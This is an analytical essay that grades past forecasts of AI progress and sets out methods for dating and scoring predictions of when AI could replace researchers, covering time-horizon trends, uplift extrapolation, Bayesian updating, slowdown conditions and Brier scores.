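Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But language models improved faster than expected in general, so the results aren't independent and the true figure is much smaller.

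Across all 38 settled questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the rule.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't underestimate every technology, and they may overestimate progress most when it depends on building expensive plants.

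The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

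The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026 about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by December.

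These experts still gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. Their definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. Their underestimates of short-term progress are only a weak reason to doubt the 2050 date, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

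People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and followers of its publisher. Half of them expected AI to do every task better than people by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
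| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

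Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People who expect the same AI test scores next year can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### Mathematics that fell early

In 14 months, FrontierMath's hardest tier went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. The 97.6% is for a revised set of problems, so the two scores aren't perfectly comparable, but no plausible revision explains a rise of more than 90 points.

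Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems are harder to grade because the answer can depend on the prize's rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027.

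Mayland had noticed that the question relies on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which recognises a solution only once it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI's proof can't meet those conditions before late 2028. The answer for 2027 should therefore be "no", even though AI produced a proof in 2026. The answer for 2030 could also be "no", since the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier solution.

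A smaller group of 17 people gave a median forecast of December 2035 on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). The question requires a peer-reviewed paper and an AI system "operating independently". Whoever resolves the question will have to decide whether agents that OpenAI's managers moved between problems were operating independently.

The most accurate forecast came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and so had an obvious stake in the subject. At the start of 2025, he said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, which pointed to the middle of 2026. A solution came from a competitor about two months after that.

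### Amodei's 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code. In October 2025, a month after the six-month mark, he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. A post on the Redwood Research blog questioned even this narrower claim.

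The forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong for the world as a whole. Anthropic makes coding agents and uses them heavily, yet even after that date Claude wrote only somewhere above 80% of the code merged there, so AI can't have written 90% of everyone's code by then. For Anthropic alone, the forecast was roughly on time if one counts all the code that AI produces, or some months late if one counts only the code the company keeps. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to settle this.

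### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding in March 2027 and the rest of AI research within months. It described one path they found plausible, but their median forecasts were for later dates.

By early 2026, AI Futures estimated that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in its scenario. The scenario predicted automated coding 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until about March 2028, which fits AI Futures' conclusion that the milestone would arrive in 2028.

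The forecasters moved their dates both later and earlier. The Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. By December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for it was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. About three months later, their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In November 2026, the project moved its dates earlier again.

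Part of the reason is that small changes in assumptions have large effects. In the spring update, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. If a working year has 2,000 hours and AI starts from a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, it needs 12 doublings under the old assumptions, which take 66 months, and 10.4 under the new ones, which take 42 months. The project's model is more complicated, but this sketch shows how two reasonable revisions can move a date by two years.

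METR's November estimate of the doubling time was even shorter, about 3.6 months. The spring move to earlier dates was in the right direction, at least on this measure.

### Cotra, Greenblatt and forecasts that aged quickly

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because METR had already measured a time horizon of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

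Cotra judged the forecast about ten months before its deadline. METR has since switched to harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours in November. If those tasks count, the January forecast was nearly right and its withdrawal was premature. The models would presumably have scored higher on the old tasks. Forecasters should therefore specify which version of a test they mean, or how to settle the forecast if the testers replace it.

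Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar mistake more specifically in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering). For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On such tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result.

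Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. But according to the same post, AI's time horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and 40 to 60 times shorter than on easily checked tasks. Greenblatt also found that AI's judgement was the main obstacle to automating small safety research projects, and thought it was improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks.

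### OpenAI's research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) traces OpenAI's two targets to October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first target "according to our measurements".

That claim is fair by OpenAI's definition, which only requires well-defined tasks under human direction. But the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction people may provide. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at only 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the target had required success at most multi-day tasks without help, OpenAI would almost certainly have missed it. Altman had also described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands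 of chips, but OpenAI gave no chip count in September.

The target was therefore a good assistant, and an outside examiner would have had few criteria for judging whether it had been met. eWeek describes the result as a layer of agents that work in parallel on limited parts of a project while people decide what needs doing.

OpenAI reports strong progress towards the March 2028 target. It describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance AI research "under human supervision", so OpenAI could meet this target too without replacing its researchers. It could also miss the date for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer after a security incident.

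### Were forecasts too slow on ability and too fast on effects?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has suggested that AI models become impressive at the rate optimists expect, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics expect. If he is right, most forecasts should have underestimated how fast AI's measured abilities would improve and overestimated how fast it would affect work and research.

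| Forecast | Subject | Error | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, four AI questions | Ability | Too slow | The organisers |
| Expert panel, hard programming problems | Ability | Too slow | The organisers |
| 2025 survey, five benchmarks | Ability | Two too slow, two about right, one too fast | The organisers and Epoch AI |
| *AI 2027*, overall pace to early 2026 | Mostly ability | Too fast | The forecasters |
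| Time saved in METR's early-2025 trial | Effect | Too fast | METR |
| 90% of code | Effect | Too fast, except perhaps at Anthropic | Amodei and critics |
| 2025 survey, public concern | Effect | Too fast | The organisers and Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey, revenue | Effect | Too slow | The organisers and Epoch AI |
| Greenblatt's speedup of AI research in 2026 | Effect | Probably too slow | METR |

The first half of the hypothesis holds for experts and superforecasters in general, but not for people who follow AI closely, whose forecasts for 2025 were about right. It also doesn't hold for *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred. The accuracy of forecasts about ability seems to depend as much on who makes them as on what they are about.

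Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Economists, machine-learning experts and the developers themselves all expected AI to save time in METR's trial, but it slowed the developers down. In the 2025 survey, however, even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Greenblatt's forecast for the speedup of AI research in 2026 also looks too low compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic, though that estimate is much less certain than the revenue figures.

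*AI 2027* generally predicted events earlier than they happened, but it did not overestimate how much AI would help research. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithms improve twice as fast by late 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, Cotra's formula implies that algorithms were improving about 2.4 times as fast in October 2026. That is in line with the scenario, though the estimate is very uncertain.

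The errors may have depended more on whether a computer can check the work than on the distinction between ability and effects. Forecasters most clearly underestimated the speed of progress in competition mathematics, programming and hacking, where developers can train a model on automatically scored problems and the model can test its own attempts. METR's trial involved large projects that the participants knew well and that had high standards, so passing a test wasn't enough. This explanation was made after the results were known, and a few contrary cases could overturn it.

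Hardly any forecasts about choosing research questions or judging which results matter have been scored, because there is no agreed way to score them. Forecasts about work as a whole have the same problem. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid tasks machines could do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% within five years and 60% within ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2023, and there is still no count of paid tasks to compare with the 40%. The forecasts that proved too slow were about work that computers can check, so a forecaster who moves every date earlier because of them is assuming that forecasts about other work are also too slow.

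## Putting a date on replacement and scoring the forecast

A forecast of replacement should give a probability for each year, because a single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. Someone who says "2029" might mean that replacement by then is as likely as not, or that it is nearly certain. Forecasters can get these probabilities by extending trends in what AI can do or in how much it speeds people up, or by starting from past cases and updating with new evidence.

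### Extending the time-horizon trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI's abilities in human terms. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length measures how hard a task is rather than how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

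An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

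In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If *H₀* is the current horizon, *H\** the horizon AI would need and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

T = d × log₂(H\*/H₀)

The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
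|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| Ten working years | September 2029 | June 2032 |

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reported that growth had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) took up a large part of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so growth hadn't slowed by November. A forecaster who thinks the slowdown is only delayed should give some weight to the last column.

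Even large errors in the horizons shift the forecast date only slightly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that would shift the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

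Estimates for a single model are much less certain. METR's time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months apart. The old task set had too few long tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that results became more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models approached the upper limit of the test. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

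The formula also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step. Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, each doubling was about equally hard. Growth through that easy range is therefore a poor guide to future growth, which is a reason to use only the recent trend.

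### Why no time horizon amounts to replacement

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the time-horizon chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR itself gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job:

- The people who set the times were new to each task, and someone who knows a project well can do far more in eight hours.
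- Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields.
- Each task has clear instructions and a computer can score the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer measures of success.

Longer tasks of the same kind wouldn't remove the last problem, because an AI system might complete year-long projects that somebody else has specified and still be unable to decide which project is worth a year. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to its Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, which shows how much the threshold is a guess.

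AI might also replace researchers before it reaches a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could do them at the same time. If agents learn to divide a year's research into short pieces and combine the results, a horizon of a few days might be enough.

Horizons on real work seem to be much shorter than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast date by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew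 much more slowly than the estimated horizons from June to October, and a fixed delay won't correct the forecast if the gap keeps widening.

### Extending the uplift trend

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version with three inputs: the present uplift *U₀*, the uplift *U\** that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the doubling time *d*. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI adds. The wait is

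T = d × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

These are Kokotajlo's median inputs from August 2026, with the evidence behind them.

| Input | Median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2 | A METR trial that suggested 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4 |
| Doubling time of uplift minus one | 5 months | Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months |
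| Uplift of an Automated Coder | 20 | The project's full model, which gives 32 |

With these inputs, the wait is 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months, ending around May 2028. In the Anthropic surveys, the part AI added rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase that implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. He also lowered the required uplift from 32 to 20 because AI can complete coding tasks even when it is less efficient than people.

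Disagreement about the present matters most. Suppose the doubling time is six months and an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 17:

- If present uplift is 2, the wait is 6 × log₂(16/1) = 24 months.
- If it is 1.2, the wait is 6 × log₂(16/0.2) ≈ 38 months.
- If it is 1.04, the wait is 6 × log₂(16/0.04) ≈ 52 months.

Raising the required uplift from 17 to 33 adds only six months to each of these estimates. So two people who agree about the trend, and agree that AI currently helps engineers only modestly, can still disagree by more than a year about the date.

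The threshold for uplift is easier to estimate than the threshold for a time horizon. But METR can measure a time horizon by running tests, while estimates of present uplift depend heavily on employees' self-reports. Constant exaggeration would make the forecast date too early, and growing exaggeration would be worse because it would also make the doubling time look too short.

The model also gives a date only for automated coding. A company could reach that point while its researchers still chose the experiments and interpreted them. The evidence conflicts on how long automating those tasks would take. Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks whose answers can be checked. In METR's November evaluation, models did badly on work that is harder to check, such as designing tests of AI. A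 forecaster has to add a separate, uncertain estimate of the time this stage would take.

### Turning a wait into yearly probabilities

Suppose a forecaster extends the uplift trend, adds time for the rest of the researchers' work, and gets a median wait of 36 months from January 2027. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that the wait is under 18 months and a 10% chance that it is over 72 months. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, these three numbers determine a probability for every year.

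The trend might also stop, or it might never have measured the right thing. To allow for this, the forecaster can combine the result with a slower forecast that puts only two percentage points of probability on replacement in each of the next five years. The last column gives the two forecasts equal weight.

| When AI replaces the researchers | Uplift trend | Slower view | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
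| 2027 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 21% | 2% | 11.5% |
| 2029 | 27% | 2% | 14.5% |
| 2030 | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 2031 | 13% | 2% | 7.5% |
| Later or never | 17% | 90% | 53.5% |

In the mixed forecast, 2029 is the most likely single year for replacement, but the chance that it happens by the end of 2031 is still below half. A headline that gave only the most likely year would make the forecaster sound confident that replacement was about three years away.

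Halstead makes a similar correction. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, mainly because of unknown problems that the model might not account for. The size of such a correction is a matter of judgement, but making no correction assumes that the model is right.

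### Starting from past cases and updating

A forecaster who distrusts trends can start from how often machines have replaced experts before. The cases of radiologists, translators, human computers and structural biologists are too few to give a reliable rate, so the starting probability, or prior, is partly a guess. Suppose the prior is 30% that AI will replace the researchers at a leading AI company by the end of 2030.

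In 2027, an outside group publishes a trial in which AI alone does nearly as well on research projects as people with AI. The forecaster thinks such a result is 60% likely by then if AI is on course to replace the researchers, and 20% likely if it isn't. The result is three times as likely under replacement, so the odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70, and the probability rises from 30% to 90/160 ≈ 56%.

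The forecaster should also decide in advance what to conclude if the result doesn't appear. Its absence has a probability of 40% under replacement and 80% otherwise, so the odds of replacement become 12 to 56 and the probability falls from 30% to about 18%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a positive result but keep it at 30% after a year without one is not updating consistently.

The simplest way to spread the 56% over the four years from 2027 to 2030 is to assume that, if replacement hasn't happened yet, it has the same chance of happening each year. That chance is about 19%, which gives probabilities of 19%, 15%, 12% and 10% for the four years. If AI keeps improving, the chance should rise over time, so more of the 56% belongs in the later years.

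### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose three indicators are each three times as likely to appear if AI is replacing scientists as if it is not. Together they raise a 30% prior probability of replacement to 92% if they are independent, but only to 56% if the second and third repeat the first.

Benchmark scores often provide overlapping evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. The faster progress may therefore have a single cause. A forecaster should weigh a second indicator by how much more likely it is if AI is replacing scientists than if it isn't, *given the first indicator*. For example, if the first indicator is three times as likely under replacement, and the second is only 1.5 times as likely given the first,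 together they raise a 30% probability of replacement to 66%. Two independent indicators, each three times as likely under replacement, would raise it to 79%.

Forecasting models can also agree because they share assumptions. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the date of an Automated Coder in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and all three use the same projection of how fast AI will improve. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. The project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland did look at results from the simple uplift model before choosing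 inputs for the full one.

### The dates people now hold

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers obsolete, would exist before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

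The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
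| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels in Anthropic's index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on about a year of data from Anthropic. If hiring or extra chips caused much of that company's acceleration, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

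The last method is a form of Bayesian updating. The project simulates many possible futures, discards those that don't match what happened, and checks when the rest reach the milestone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November, so the method relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model.

METR's estimate is also too uncertain to treat as exact. Suppose there was a 4% chance beforehand that the speedup would be at least 1.7, and that METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it was true and 10% of the time if it wasn't. METR's report would then raise the probability that the speedup is that large to 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096) = 20%. A forecaster who thinks the August model was badly wrong can reasonably go higher, but then has less reason to trust the same model's prediction for February 2027. Lifland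 and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulated futures to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'*, a November 2026 article by the news site Nextgov/FCW. These dates are for different events, and a Superhuman AI Researcher might replace only scientists who work on AI, while superintelligence would be able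 to replace scientists in every field.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's report, which is evidence about automating AI research, doesn't address the usual reason for expecting superintelligence much later. People who expect it much later usually think that other fields will hold it back, for instance because AI developers can't easily collect the data they would need. This objection matters more for biologists and chemists than for machine-learning researchers. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments, which METR hadn't ruled out, probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

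The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take much longer. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and have to reorganise their work around it. Newsroom America reported that, after METR's November update, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Their argument about slow adoption is stronger for hospitals and universities than for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it.

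A view about 2028 or 2050 is more useful if evidence could count against it before then. Each observation in this table would be surprising if the view beside it were right, though the forecasters didn't choose these observations.

| View | Observation by December 2027 that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | A new outside assessment in mid-2027 finds that AI still makes Anthropic's progress less than twice as fast |
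| Mowshowitz: somewhat under 50% for 2027, likely by the end of 2028 | Anthropic's index still shows no work at AL5 (fully autonomous) in autumn 2027 |
| Sentinel: superhuman AI in about 2028 | Public models are still below 90 hours on METR's current tasks in November 2027 |
| Patel: superintelligence by 2030 | OpenAI's agents still need help with most tasks that take a person four to eight hours |
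| Tadepalli: no superintelligence in 2027 | METR's staff find most AI-designed tests useful, and models match experts in several fields outside AI |
| Naam: real work lags far behind the forecasts | OpenAI's internal time horizon grows faster than METR's for a year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: decades | Several large employers outside the AI industry cut research hours by a quarter, and their output holds up |

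The 90-hour figure comes from the time-horizon formula. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 89 hours a year later, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 270. A result near 90 would mean growth had returned to its old pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption across the whole economy, so evidence from other industries is a better test of their view than evidence from an AI company.

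None of these observations would refute a view by itself. Anthropic's rules on human approval, for example, might keep its index at zero for AL5. The forecaster should say beforehand how far each observation would move the probability.

### If companies or governments slow down

A deliberate slowdown would move the date without showing that anyone had misjudged the technology. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for this. In August it decided that they apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to combine such a forecast with the chance of a slowdown:

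P(replacement) = P(no slowdown) × P(replacement if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(replacement if slowdown)

If the chance of replacement by the end of 2028 is 60% without a slowdown and 15% with one, and a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall chance is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 15% = 42%. Two forecasters who give 60% and 42% may therefore agree completely about AI, if the first is assuming no slowdown and the second is allowing for the possibility of one.

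Conditional forecasts need to define their conditions. Otherwise, when 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, a forecaster can call any delayed release a substantial slowdown. A slowdown might count as substantial if a law or public agreement makes at least two of the three leading companies stop training larger models for at least three months. If that happens before the deadline, the forecast is void.

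Voiding forecasts when AI is slowed down can bias the scores, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it seems close to replacing scientists. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with an 80% chance of replacement by 2028 if nobody intervenes, or a slow path, with a 20% chance. The overall chance without intervention is 50%. But if a slowdown is 60% likely on the fast path and only 10% likely on the slow one, most of the cases without a slowdown will be on the slow path. Replacement then happens in only (0.2 × 80% + 0.45 × 20%)/0.65 ≈ 38% of those cases, so a forecaster who correctly said 50% would look overconfident. It helps to publish the chance of a slowdown along with separate forecasts for replacement with and without one, and to specify whether the forecast is about what would happen if nobody intervened or about the cases in which nobody does.

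### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. One who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

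The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards you for reporting the probability you actually believe. If you believe an event is 70% likely and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you say 100% instead, your expected score is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

One can score a forecast that covers several years by scoring its probability that replacement has happened by the end of each year, then averaging the scores. The next table does this for the three invented forecasts above, using the years 2027 to 2030.

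| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2030 | Score if replacement happens in 2029 | Score if it hasn't happened by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trend | 70% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Slower view | 8% | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| Equal mix | 39% | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The equal mix never gets the best score, but it avoids the worst one in both cases. Either outcome is still only one event, and the four yearly results aren't independent tests. The forecaster with the slower view would get an excellent score if replacement came in January 2031.

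Long-range claims therefore need to come with short-range questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to each of ten different events in 2027 and another gives 30%. If seven of them happen, the forecasters' average Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.37, where lower is better, and readers can compare their accuracy on these events three years before the main deadline.

The forecasting questions have to be ones that people with opposing long-range views would answer differently. Both groups often give similar answers to questions about next year's benchmark scores, as they did in the survey on AI progress in 2025. Questions about the share of long tasks that agents complete without help, or about how much people add to AI's results in a controlled trial, should separate the two groups better.

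*AI 2027* shows how to use short-range predictions to revise a long-range one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and estimated that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, a preliminary estimate based on more data was 75%. The AI Futures Project says an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

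The averaging method makes as much difference as the new data did. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each 2025 prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in July 2027, instead of March 2028 at 65%. Forecasters should choose the averaging method before they see the results.

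Ranges can be scored as well as dates. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Each of those probabilities can be scored as a yes-or-no forecast. If the horizon is 27 hours at the end of the year, Cotra scores 0.04 on both. But a confidence interval like the one for Opus 4.6 would cover both thresholds, so the rules should base the outcome on the central estimate.

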